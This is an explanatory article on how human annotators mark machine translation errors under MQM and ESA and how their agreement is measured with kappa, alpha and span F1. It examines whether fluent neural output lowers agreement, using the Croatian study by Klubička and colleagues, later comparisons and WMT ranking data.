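# Whether fluent machine output makes errors harder to judge and lowers annotator agreement

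## How do people mark errors in machine output, and how is their agreement measured?

Computer programs can score the quality of machine translations, but researchers still treat human judgement as the standard. To get it, they usually pay bilingual readers, called annotators or raters, to compare the output with its source and mark the errors. Two annotators often mark the same translation differently, and the extent to which their judgements match is called inter-annotator agreement.

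In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) compared three systems and found that their two annotators agreed least about the one with the most fluent output. The researchers suggested that its errors were harder to detect and more debatable. How strongly the result supports that suggestion depends partly on what annotators do when they mark an error, and on how researchers calculate agreement from the marks.

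### What an annotator sees and does

Suppose the source is the German sentence "Die Apotheke schließt mittwochs um zwölf", which means that the pharmacy closes at twelve on Wednesdays. The machine produces:

> The pharmacy opens at twelve in Wednesdays.

The annotator sees the two sentences together, usually with the rest of the document around them, and highlights whatever is wrong. Each highlighted stretch is called an error span, and this translation has two. "Opens" is an accuracy error, because it does not give the meaning of the source. "In" is a fluency error, a fault in the English regardless of the German source. An English speaker who knows no German would notice "in" immediately but would have no reason to doubt "opens". If only the preposition were corrected, the sentence would read well, but people who relied on it would still find the pharmacy closed.

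Real errors often don't fit neatly into one category. Klubička and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about "websites" whose Croatian translation had a singular noun and a plural verb. Because the English noun was plural, their guidelines required annotators to mark a single accuracy error, on the noun. An annotator who forgets that rule will mark a grammatical error instead, because the noun and verb don't match.

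### MQM and ESA

Most recent work uses one of two marking schemes. The older one, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of European Union research projects that began in 2012. It is a catalogue of error types from which each user picks a suitable set. Many later studies use the set that Freitag, Foster and colleagues chose in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021).

Under their guidelines, the annotator works through a document segment by segment (a segment is one or more sentences) and highlights each error as narrowly as possible, so two mistranslated words count as two errors. If the translation leaves something out, the annotator highlights the untranslated words in the source. The annotator then gives each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a subcategory, such as mistranslation or grammar. The annotator also rates its severity as major for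 a true error of translation or grammar, minor for a smaller imperfection, or neutral for a matter of taste. The annotator marks at most five errors in a segment. If a segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors, the annotator gives it a single mark, "non-translation".

The sentence's score is the sum of the points for its errors. A major error counts for 5 points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, a neutral mark 0 and a non-translation 25. If the annotator marks "opens" as a major mistranslation and "in" as a minor grammatical error, the pharmacy sentence scores 6, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Freitag and colleagues chose these weights by trying several combinations on 10,000 random resamplings of their test sets. They kept the one that gave the most stable ranking of systems across two language pairs and also matched the ranking that professional translators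 produced with simple scores.

Error Span Annotation, or ESA, drops the error categories. In the version introduced in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), the annotator first highlights every error in the translation and labels it minor (style, grammar or word choice could be better) or major (the meaning has changed seriously, or the text is hard to read). The highlight need not be exact to the character. For omissions, the annotator marks the word "[MISSING]", which follows the translation. With all the marks in view, the annotator then scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 means some of the meaning is preserved and 66 means most of it is. The tutorial uses a German sentence about a dog that ran outside. The translation "The dog walked outside" gets a minor mark and 80 points, while "The dog stayed inside" gets a major mark and 20.

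ESA leaves the score to the annotator because a sum of penalties grows with the length of the text. Under MQM, a passage with two major errors receives 10 penalty points, and the same passage repeated would receive 20, though the translation is no worse. In practice, the two approaches weight errors similarly. When Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues looked for the weights that best reproduced their ESA annotators' own scores, a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one, close to MQM's ratio of 5 to 1. ESA is also cheaper, because annotators typically needed 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and did not have to be MQM specialists, whose hourly rate was double.

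The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main public comparison of systems, now relies on ESA. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document at once, and WMT adopted it for 2026. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the resulting release contains 561,481 error spans across 48 systems. Of these spans, 49.1% are marked as major, but none has an error category, so researchers who want to know whether people disagree more about accuracy or fluency have to classify the spans afterwards.

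### How the output has changed

The machine translations that annotators judge are much more fluent than those of fifteen years ago. Phrase-based translation, dominant until about 2016, assembled each sentence from stored phrase pairs, so the right words turned up in the wrong order or with endings that did not match. Neural translation produces the sentence with a single network trained on whole sentences. The first successful systems used recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. Klubička and colleagues found that their neural system was far more grammatical than its phrase-based rivals but left out more of the source. Transformers, which relate all the words of a passage to one another at once, soon replaced recurrent networks and made the output even smoother. In the translations from 2020 that Freitag and colleagues studied, annotators rated only 1.8% of fluency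 errors as major from English into German, against 24.2% of accuracy errors; from Chinese into English the shares were 10.5% and 69.3%. Large language models, which are Transformers trained on text of every kind, have since taken over much of the work, as *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) notes in its subtitle.

Language models can also follow instructions about tone or terminology, and WMT (2026) counts a failure to follow them as an error in the rules of its translation task. A translation can contain such an error and still read fluently. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, estimate that 60% of one set of translations meant for Egyptian readers came out in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. These translations were still accurate renderings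 of the source.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Annotators differ in how many errors they mark. Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (2014), gave the same 150 English translations of Spanish sentences to four professional translators. One found 98 problems and another found 255.

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Take 100 sentences and ask two annotators whether each contains an error:

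| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A: no error | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 sentences, so raw agreement is 0.70. That flatters them, because two people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.70. Pe is the agreement expected if each annotator gave the same proportion of "error" answers but assigned them at random. A says "error" for 60% of the sentences and B for 50%, so by chance both would say "error" for 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of them and "no error" for 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Pe is the sum of these, 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. This is two fifths of the way from chance agreement, which is 0, to perfect agreement, which is 1. A negative value means agreement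 is worse than chance.

Lommel and colleagues note that, because kappa corrects for chance and annotators in doubt do not choose at random, it may understate how far they agree. Kappa can also shift when errors become rare, because Pe depends on how often each annotator answers "error". Researchers commonly label ranges of kappa with words such as "fair" or "moderate", but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, points out that the cut-offs are not universally accepted.

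Kappa compares two annotators who choose between categories. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of annotators, with missing data and with scores. For scores it takes distance into account, so 80 against 78 counts as a much smaller disagreement than 80 against 20. For the table above, alpha also comes to 0.40. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, but translation scores seldom reach it. Almaghout and colleagues computed alpha for the ESA scores that people gave at WMT in 2025 and found it below 0.667 for nearly all language pairs. They doubt that the threshold is realistic for so difficult a task. The clearest exception was Egyptian Arabic, at more than 0.90, but annotators there were told to give zero to anything in the wrong variety of Arabic,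 and most of the material was, so the high agreement owes more to an easy rule than to fine judgement.

### Sentences, words and spans

Kappa and alpha require a list of items to judge. Error marking has no such list because each annotator decides how many errors there are and where each begins and ends. Researchers therefore have to choose a unit of comparison. They can check whether both annotators found an error in the sentence, gave the same verdict on each word, or marked matching spans.

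Researchers usually measure agreement on spans with F1. They treat one annotator's spans as the answer key and compare the second annotator's spans with it. Precision is the share of the second annotator's spans that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's spans that the second annotator also marked. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Swapping the annotators does not change F1. Unlike kappa, F1 does not correct for agreement by chance.

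The choice of unit matters more than one might expect. Suppose that annotator A marks "opens" and "in" in the pharmacy sentence, while B marks only "opens at twelve". These are the results:

| Way of counting | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Sentence: does it contain an error? | 1.00 |
| Word: raw agreement over seven words | 0.57 |
| Word: kappa | 0.09 |
| Span F1, any overlap counts as a match | 0.67 |
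| Span F1, only identical spans match | 0.00 |
| F1 over highlighted characters | 0.45 |

All six figures describe the same marks, but there is no fixed way to convert one into another. Lommel and colleagues show a German sentence on which two annotators had a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.72 over words. Their agreement on which types of error it contained was only 0.5, because one marked two types and the other marked only one. On a Spanish sentence, two annotators listed the same types of error, for an agreement of 1.0, but their kappa over words was 0.53 because they drew the spans differently.

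Each unit misleads in a different way. Counting by sentence treats two annotators as agreeing even when each has found an error that the other missed. Counting by word inflates agreement because most words in a decent translation are fine. If two annotators each mark a single, different word in a twenty-word sentence, their raw agreement is 0.90 even though they share no error. Span F1 depends on how strictly the spans must match. For one set of human MQM marks from 2023, Almaghout and colleagues report an F1 of 0.51 when any overlap counts and 0.43 by character; for major errors it was 0.45 and for minor ones 0.33. WMT (2026) also gives only partial credit in its automated evaluation task when two overlapping spans differ in severity.

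A kappa of 0.5 from one study can't be compared with an F1 of 0.5 from another, and two kappas are comparable only if the researchers counted the same unit in the same way. Klubička and colleagues obtained higher values than Lommel and colleagues, but they advise readers to treat the comparison with caution because they counted by sentence, whereas Lommel and colleagues counted by word.

### Consistency and correctness

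Agreement measures whether annotators are consistent with one another, not whether they are correct, so two annotators who overlook the same error still agree. James warns that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect an ambiguous text.

Something similar happened with the Spanish sentence, which ended in a quotation where the machine had translated "You're" as "Es" ("is"). One of three annotators marked the word. The researchers consulted a native speaker and concluded that it was certainly an error. The two annotators who didn't mark it were the same two who agreed perfectly when agreement was counted by sentence.

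## Where does the claim come from, and what did the original study find?

Klubička and colleagues made their suggestion about fluent output in two sentences of a paper on another subject. They wanted to find out how many errors of each kind their three systems made when translating from English into Croatian, and they measured agreement to check how reliable the annotations were.

### How the annotators worked

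Croatian words change their endings for case, number, gender and person, and words that belong together need matching endings. English marks few of these distinctions, so a system translating from English often has to infer the ending from the rest of the sentence. The first of the three systems was an ordinary phrase-based one. The second was a "factored" phrase-based system, which also chose a grammatical description for each Croatian word and favoured common sequences of these descriptions. The third was a recurrent neural network. All three trained on the same 4.8 million sentence pairs. They scored 0.254, 0.270 and 0.309 respectively on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation.

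The researchers drew 100 sentences at random from a 1,000-sentence news test set. Each system translated all 100, and both annotators marked all 300 translations. Both were native speakers of Croatian with a master's degree in English linguistics and information science, and both had used MQM before. They classified errors using a version of MQM adapted to Slavic languages, with separate labels for words that fail to match in number, gender, case or person.

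For each sentence, the annotator saw the English source, a human translation into Croatian and the three machine translations, all at once. Nothing on the screen identified the systems. The annotators could annotate the translations in any order, and they occasionally discussed how to approach a difficult or ambiguous sentence.

This set-up made errors easier to find, because an annotator who can see a correct translation and two competing ones is less likely to overlook a wrong meaning than one who has only the source. It also weakened the blinding, since anyone looking at two clumsy translations and a smooth one could guess which was neural. The conversations probably raised agreement, but the researchers don't report which sentences the annotators discussed. The real gap in agreement between the systems was wider than the published one if these were mostly neural translations, and narrower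 if they were mostly garbled phrase-based ones.

One of the two annotators was the first author, Klubička, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Klubička also wrote the human translations in the test set, according to *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of an English to Croatian Hybrid Machine Translation System* (Klubička, 2017), a master's thesis based on the same annotations of the two phrase-based systems. So only one annotator had already decided how each sentence should read in Croatian. That could easily produce disagreement, but presumably for all three systems, so it does not obviously explain a difference between them.

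### The overall figures

The researchers calculated kappa by sentence, in two ways. The "any errors" figure depends only on whether each annotator found something wrong in the sentence. The "all errors" figure also depends on the category, so two annotators who both object to a sentence but label the problem differently count as disagreeing.

| | Phrase-based | Factored | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
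| Kappa, any errors | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Kappa, all errors | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Errors marked by annotator 1 | 317 | 276 | 178 |
| Errors marked by annotator 2 | 264 | 199 | 132 |
| Share of words marked as wrong | 26.3% | 21.2% | 12.8% |

Both annotators found the fewest errors in the neural output, and both kappas fell as the number of errors fell. Confusion over labels can't be the whole reason, because the "any errors" figure doesn't depend on labels and still fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

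The timing of the fall in agreement fits the fluency explanation less well. The factored phrase-based system was only a little more fluent than the ordinary one. The two annotators together marked 641 words as fluency errors in the ordinary system's output, 518 in the factored system's and 188 in the neural system's. If fluency were driving the fall in agreement, most of it should have come with the switch to the neural system. But the "all errors" kappa fell by 0.07 between the two phrase-based systems and by only 0.05 between the factored and neural systems. The "any errors" kappa fell by 0.13 and then 0.16, which is closer to the expected pattern but still far more even than the change in fluency.

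The gap between the annotators' totals followed a similar pattern. Annotator 1 marked 20% more errors than annotator 2 in the phrase-based output, 39% more in the factored output and 35% more in the neural output. Klubička splits the totals for the first two systems into fluency and accuracy errors, and the gap is entirely in fluency. Annotator 1 marked 214 fluency errors in the phrase-based output and 184 in the factored output, while annotator 2 marked 139 and 106. Annotator 2 was slightly stricter on accuracy, with 125 errors against 103 in the phrase-based output and 93 against 92 in the factored output. So the annotators had different standards for acceptable Croatian even when the output wasn't neural.

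A hundred sentences is also a small sample for comparing kappas. If each annotator had found an error in 90 of them, disagreement about four sentences would give a kappa of 0.78, and disagreement about six would give 0.67. The researchers found that the systems differed significantly in their number of errors, but they didn't test whether the kappas differed significantly.

### Which kinds of error the annotators disagreed about

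The fall varied widely across categories. The last three columns of the table below give the number of words the two annotators together marked for each kind of error, with the systems in the same order as before.

| | Kappa: phrase-based | Factored | Neural | Words: phrase-based | Factored | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all kinds) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 369 | 291 | 266 |
| Mistranslation | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 289 | 230 | 197 |
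| Omission | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 35 | 23 | 49 |
| Untranslated | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.02 | 23 | 19 | 6 |
| Fluency (all kinds) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 641 | 518 | 188 |
| Word order | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 84 | 64 | 22 |
| Tense | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 61 | 51 | 20 |
| Case | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 222 | 122 | 46 |

Agreement on fluency errors fell from 0.50 in the phrase-based output to 0.29 in the neural output, while agreement on mistranslations rose from 0.51 to 0.58. These results fit poorly with the idea that smooth sentences conceal errors. Smooth sentences should best conceal wrong meanings and missing content, which leave no trace in the Croatian, but the annotators agreed slightly better on both in the neural output. Agreement on omissions was still low for every system, with a kappa below 0.40, however smooth the surrounding text was.

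Within fluency, agreement held steady for some kinds of error and fell sharply for others. The number of words marked for wrong case fell from 222 to 46, but kappa stayed the same. A preposition in Croatian requires a particular case, so there is little to disagree about. Croatian word order is fairly free, so a reader often has to decide whether an unusual order is wrong, and kappa for word order fell from 0.56 to 0.21. This contrast fits the idea that the remaining errors are more debatable, at least where judging them is a matter of taste rather than rules. But the pattern was picked out afterwards from a long list of categories, and the neural figure for word order is based on only 22 marked words.

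Several of the lowest kappa values in the neural column reflect how rare the errors were more than how much the annotators disagreed. Klubička explains the 0.86 for untranslated words in the phrase-based systems by saying that an English word left in a Croatian sentence is unambiguous and easy to detect. Such a word is no harder to see in a neural translation, but the annotators marked only six there. If two annotators each mark two sentences out of a hundred and choose different ones, kappa is −0.02, the value in the table. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) reports the same problem in another set of translations, where correcting for chance reduced agreement on rare kinds of error to zero.

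Neither annotator marked any passage from the neural system as "unintelligible", so they agreed on every sentence. The published kappa of 0.00 for this category therefore does not indicate disagreement. Kappa is undefined here because observed and chance agreement are both 1, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

### The remark and the warning

Klubička and colleagues called the drop for the neural system "a bit striking". They offered the "intuition" that errors in such fluent output were less clear-cut and harder to detect. In the next sentence, which begins "Or rather", they called the errors "more debatable" and said the labels depended on the annotators' interpretation instead of some objective truth.

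Annotators may disagree because an error is hard to detect and some of them miss it, or because it is debatable and they may all see the passage but differ on whether it is an error at all. The wording suggests that the researchers preferred the second explanation, but they did not drop the first.

They then warned that the comparison between systems was "likely not that meaningful", because the outputs differed in length and so the samples were not quite the same size. The caution is sensible, but the reason is weak. The neural translations averaged 18.36 words and the phrase-based ones 18.99, a difference of about 3%, and agreement was measured over sentences, with 100 for each system. The small sample, the small number of errors in many categories, and kappa's sensitivity to error frequency are better reasons for caution.

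The comment that the errors were more debatable first appeared in the extended paper of 2018, though not in its abstract or conclusion. The researchers presented it only as an interpretation of their figures. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena had already published the falling kappas of 0.56, 0.49 and 0.44 without that comment in *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017). That paper also gave no separate kappas for accuracy as a whole, fluency as a whole or "any errors". The thesis from the same year notes the fall from 0.56 to 0.49 between the phrase-based systems but offers no reason for it. Others later made a similar suggestion about a newer neural system in *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* (2020).

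### Three claims in one

The remark, together with the figures it was meant to explain, contains three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. **Missed errors.** Annotators overlook a larger share of the errors when the text is fluent.
2. **Disputed errors.** When annotators do notice a possible error in fluent text, they are more likely to disagree about whether it is one.
3. **Falling agreement.** Agreement between annotators therefore goes down as the quality of the translations goes up.

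The claim about missed errors concerns attention. An annotator who misses "opens" in "The pharmacy opens at twelve" will accept that it is an error as soon as someone points to the German verb. If the claim is right, annotators should find fewer of the errors that researchers have already identified in fluent text than in clumsy text. Annotators should also accept most of the errors that a colleague marked and they missed, and the two should agree more after a second reading.

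Disagreements over whether something is an error should persist after a second reading. Klubička and colleagues give the example of a Croatian translation that calls the first woman in space "ženska", a colloquial word roughly like "broad". They count it as an error of register, but another reader might notice the word and accept it. If such cases make up a larger share of the errors that remain in fluent text, annotators who see each other's marks should often keep their original decisions. Adding more annotators would not resolve the disagreement either, since some would object to the passage and others would not.

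The claim that agreement falls is about the agreement statistic, and it should hold well beyond one Croatian test set. Whenever people judge a worse system and a better one under the same conditions, they should agree less about the better one. The causal link, that agreement falls because errors are harder to judge, needs separate support, since either can happen without the other. Annotators can miss more errors without agreeing less if they both miss the same ones. Kappa can also fall just because errors are rarer, with no change in what annotators miss or dispute.

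The Croatian study provides one instance of falling agreement, but no direct evidence on whether annotators missed errors or disagreed about what counted as one. The marks alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose that each annotator notices a faulty passage with probability *d* and, having noticed it, calls it an error with probability *q*, and that the annotators decide independently, with the same probabilities for every passage. Each annotator then marks a given faulty passage with probability *d* × *q*, whether or not the other has marked it. This probability is 54% if annotators notice most faulty passages but often disagree about them (*d* = 0.9, *q* = 0.6), and also if they miss many but seldom disagree about those they notice (*d* = 0.6, *q* = 0.9). In both cases, annotator B is expected to mark 54% of the passages that annotator A marked, and the expected number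 of marks is the same.

The word-order errors in the thesis are an example of this. Annotator 1 marked 26 of them in the phrase-based output and 25 in the factored output, while annotator 2 marked 16 and 8, respectively. Annotator 2 may have missed some misplaced words in the slightly smoother factored output, or may have noticed them and thought the order acceptable. We can't tell which from the counts.

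To find out, the researchers would have had to ask each annotator about the passages that only the other had marked. They mention such adjudication as future work in both papers. Klubička also wished for more than two annotators and for a discussion of their differences after every hundred sentences. Even these steps would not have isolated the effect of fluency, because the neural system produced smoother Croatian but also made fewer errors, left out more of the source and produced slightly shorter sentences. Any of these differences could affect agreement.

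The annotations and the scripts for calculating agreement are public, in a repository called *mqm eng cro*. Anyone can use them to recalculate agreement by word instead of by sentence, or to see how much the kappas depend on a few sentences. The annotations don't show what an annotator noticed but decided to leave unmarked.

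## Does agreement fall whenever a better system is judged?

If agreement falls as translations improve, the drop in the Croatian study should reappear wherever the same people judge a weaker and a stronger system. Three later studies that allow this check had mixed results. Agreement halved among translators at Swiss Post, hardly changed in a study of English-to-Chinese translation, and was at least as high for the better system in a study of English-to-Irish translation, though that study covered only 20 sentences. WMT's yearly rankings from 2011 to 2016 include far more judgements, but their kappas rise and fall without a trend, and the judges, languages and rules kept changing.

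### Judging highlighted differences

*Differences between SMT and NMT Output* (Mutal, Volkart and colleagues, 2019) compared a statistical system with a Transformer, both trained on the same 2.6 million translated segments to translate German into French for Swiss Post. On a test set from the company's process manuals, the Transformer scored 68 out of 100 on BLEU and the statistical system scored 59.

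The researchers compared each system's output with Swiss Post's official translation and highlighted the differences in wording one at a time in red, so no one had to search for errors. Three translators from the company's language service saw the German source and the machine's French, but not the official translation or the type of system. For each of 143 differences per system, they said whether they would change the red part when correcting the text.

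The researchers measured agreement with Light's kappa, the average of Cohen's kappa over every pair of judges. Kappa was 0.332 for the statistical output and 0.166 for the neural output. They also tested whether each value differed from zero, and the p-values were 0.6% for the statistical system and 34% for the neural one, so the neural result is compatible with no agreement beyond chance. They did not test whether the two kappas differed from each other, and the fact that only one was significant does not show that they did.

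The highlighting makes this study unusually informative about why people disagree. Mutal and colleagues suggest in their abstract that errors are "easier to identify" in statistical output, but their translators didn't have to find the passages, which were marked in red. A translator might have misread a highlighted phrase but could hardly have overlooked it. The low agreement on neural output therefore suggests that translators judged the same passages differently, more than that they missed them.

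It is less clear whether this points to disputed *errors*, because of how the researchers chose the sentences. They wanted sentences for which only one system came close to the official translation, with a BLEU score of 85 as the cutoff. For the statistical system, they used the 353 sentences where it scored below 85 and the neural system scored above. These contained 675 differences, from which they drew 143 at random to be judged. For the neural system, they used the 77 sentences where the reverse was true, which contained exactly 143 differences. The two sets share no sentences.

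A BLEU score below 85 shows only that the wording differs from the official translation. The statistical system mistranslated a German instruction to search the premises for suspicious objects as one to search until the police arrived "après d'objets suspects" ("after suspicious objects"). In one passage, the neural system wrote "si nécessaire" where the official text had "en cas de besoin", and both mean "if necessary". At least two of the three translators would have changed 98 of the 143 statistical passages but only 21 of the 143 neural ones.

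So the translators were mostly judging acceptable French in the neural set, and some of their disagreement was about whether to change a harmless paraphrase. "Change" answers were also much rarer there, which can lower kappa on its own. The figures for particular kinds of difference are even weaker evidence. For example, kappa for word order in the neural output was negative, but only about 14 of the differences concerned word order.

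### Recurrent networks against Transformers

Antonio Toral, one of the Croatian study's three researchers, later worked with Yuying Ye to apply much the same method to English-to-Chinese translation. *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* compares a recurrent system from 2017 with a Transformer from 2019. Both systems are neural, so the comparison tests whether agreement keeps falling once the output is already fairly fluent.

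Two native speakers of Chinese marked errors in 100 sentences from each system, one recurrent and one a Transformer, with the English source and a human translation beside them. The Transformer was clearly better. One annotator marked 168 errors in the recurrent system's output and 109 in the Transformer's, and the other marked 193 and 141. The share of text they marked for fluency errors was 6.45% for the recurrent system and 3.56% for the Transformer. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.45 for the recurrent system and 0.43 for the Transformer. A difference of 0.02 on 100 sentences is too small to show that agreement fell.

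The annotators had first practised on 40 other sentences, where the gap was wider, with a kappa of 0.31 for the recurrent system and 0.22 for the Transformer. They then discussed the difficult cases and agreed on how to mark them, but were not allowed to discuss their work after that. Average kappa over the two systems rose from 0.27 in the practice round to 0.44 in the main one. Ye and Toral attribute the rise to the discussion, but practice may also have helped, and some of the sentences in the main round may have been easier.

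Agreement rose more between the rounds for the Transformer (by 0.21) than for the recurrent system (by 0.14). If the Transformer's fluency had been hiding errors from the annotators, discussing how to mark difficult cases should not have closed most of the gap between the systems. A more likely cause is that the annotators had not yet settled on marking conventions, though the initial gap of 0.09 on 40 sentences may have been chance.

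The breakdown by type of error is more interesting than the overall figure, because it resembles the Croatian one:

| | Croatian: phrase-based | Croatian: neural | Chinese: recurrent | Chinese: Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all kinds) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Mistranslation | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Omission | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Word order | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

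In both studies, annotators agreed slightly more about mistranslations and omissions in the better output, and less about word order. The drop for word order is less likely to be due to chance because it recurred with different annotators and a different language. Ye and Toral expected higher agreement on accuracy errors because they consider them less open to interpretation.

Their figures for fluency as a whole are harder to use. Kappa was 0.01 for the recurrent system and 0.07 for the Transformer, which is hard to reconcile with 0.36 and 0.24 for grammar, a category within fluency. Several of the other low values come from rare errors. Kappa for superfluous prepositions fell from 0.65 to −0.01, but only 0.04% of the Transformer's text had that error.

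Lankford, Afli and Way (2022), in *Human Evaluation of English-Irish Transformer-Based NMT*, also compared a recurrent system with a Transformer. They trained both on only 52,000 lines of European Union text because little translated Irish is available. Their best Transformer scored 7.8 BLEU points higher than their baseline recurrent system. Two native speakers of Irish, both new to MQM, used it to mark errors in 20 sentences from each system. They saw both outputs together with a human translation, did not know which system had produced which output, and occasionally discussed difficult sentences. One marked 41 errors in the recurrent output and the other marked 43, while each marked 23 in the Transformer's.

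The researchers published kappas by category but no overall figure. No category has a lower kappa for the Transformer, and several have a far higher one. Kappa rises from −0.071 to 1.0 for mistranslation and from 0.651 to 1.0 for punctuation. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what Klubička and colleagues found.

These values are weak evidence, though. Neither annotator marked any errors in five of the categories for the Transformer's output. Kappa is then undefined, as it was for "unintelligible" in the Croatian study, but Lankford and colleagues give 1.0 for four of these categories and 0.0 for the fifth, spelling. They also give 1.0 for untranslated text, where the two annotators marked only one error between them. Only one annotator can have marked it, so kappa should be 0. Grammar is among the few categories with a reasonable number of marks for both systems, 20 and 11, and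 its kappa barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.895, so agreement on grammar did not fall for the better system.

### Six years of rankings

Until 2016, judges in WMT's main evaluation ranked translations instead of marking errors. A judge saw a source sentence, a human translation and the output of five systems, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking produced ten comparisons between pairs of systems. The organisers calculated kappa from the cases in which two judges had compared the same pair on the same sentence. They counted the judges as agreeing if both preferred the same system or both called a tie.

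Czech and German are the only languages that were included every year from 2011 to 2016. The kappas below come from *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) and *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016). The last column is the unweighted average of the four directions.

| Year | Czech to English | English to Czech | German to English | English to German | Average |
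|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.400 | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.378 | 0.39 |
| 2012 | 0.311 | 0.359 | 0.385 | 0.356 | 0.35 |
| 2013, all judges | 0.244 | 0.168 | 0.299 | 0.267 | 0.24 |
| 2013, researchers only | 0.342 | 0.408 | 0.443 | 0.457 | 0.41 |
| 2014 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.37 |
| 2015 | 0.458 | 0.438 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.44 |
| 2016 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.475 | 0.369 | 0.37 |

There is no steady fall. The average in 2016 was about what it had been in 2011, and the highest value came in 2015.

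The arrival of neural translation is a poor guide to where agreement fell from 2015 to 2016. A neural system from the University of Edinburgh came first in all four of these directions in 2016. Agreement fell in three of them but rose in German to English, where the neural system won by the widest margin. Agreement also fell from 0.388 to 0.293 in Finnish to English, where a phrase-based system was still among the four systems that shared first place.

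Some of this is probably due to how ranking differs from error marking. Two judges ranking a pair of translations will agree easily if one is much better, however fluent both are, and will disagree if the two are about equally good. Bojar and colleagues explain the fall for Czech along these lines. The Czech contests included a batch of experimental systems of very similar quality, which made the comparisons harder, and the number of judges had also grown. In the data that WMT released, two judges gave the same answer in 51% of the repeated comparisons for Czech to English and 70% for German to English. The German figure is based on only 1,076 comparisons, against 18,389 for Czech.

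Judges also became less consistent with themselves. When the same person judged a comparison twice, average kappa across all languages was 0.595 in 2015 and 0.529 in 2016. If judges had disagreed with each other only because they had different standards, their agreement with their own earlier answers should not have fallen. Comparing outputs that are closer in quality would lower both kinds of agreement, and so would careless judging.

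### Why the yearly figures are hard to compare

In 2013 the organisers added paid crowd workers to the researchers ranking translations, and the crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the rankings. For English to Czech, kappa was 0.408 among the researchers and 0.075 among the crowd workers, so the low combined figure of 0.168 is weak evidence about the translations. From 2014 to 2016 only researchers did the ranking.

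The set of languages also changed: Spanish dropped out after 2013 and French after 2015, while Finnish joined in 2015 and Romanian and Turkish in 2016. The published averages over all languages, 0.405 for 2015 and 0.357 for 2016, therefore cover different languages. Over the eight translation directions that appeared in both years, average agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.37. Without Czech, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38, with decreases in four directions and increases in two.

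How organisers treat ties and near-ties also matters. In 2015 they merged outputs that differed only in punctuation and showed them to judges as one translation. In 2016 they merged only identical outputs, so judges had to decide between translations that might differ only by a comma. This could have lowered agreement even if the systems had not changed.

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) uses data from 2010 to show two further problems with older agreement figures. The organisers had included the human translation among the five outputs as a check on the judges, and people readily agree that a human translation beats a machine's. Leaving those comparisons out lowered agreement from 0.487 to 0.439. The organisers had also assumed that "better", "worse" and "tie" were equally likely by chance, although judges declared a tie in only 16.8%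 of comparisons. Estimating chance agreement from the actual answers lowered the figure further, to 0.403. About half of the decline from the original 0.487 to the published average of 0.330 for 2012 therefore comes from the method of calculation.

The test sentences were new every year, and their length affects agreement. When Bojar and colleagues left out the human translation, they found reasonably high agreement only for sentences of up to ten words; the median sentence had twenty words.

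### Figures from recent systems

WMT replaced ranking with scores after 2016, so the series of kappas ends just as neural systems were taking over. More recent data suit the question better in one respect, because annotators now mark errors. Two people annotated every segment in WMT's 2025 evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement for each language direction, but its account of the human evaluation does not break agreement down by system or by quality.

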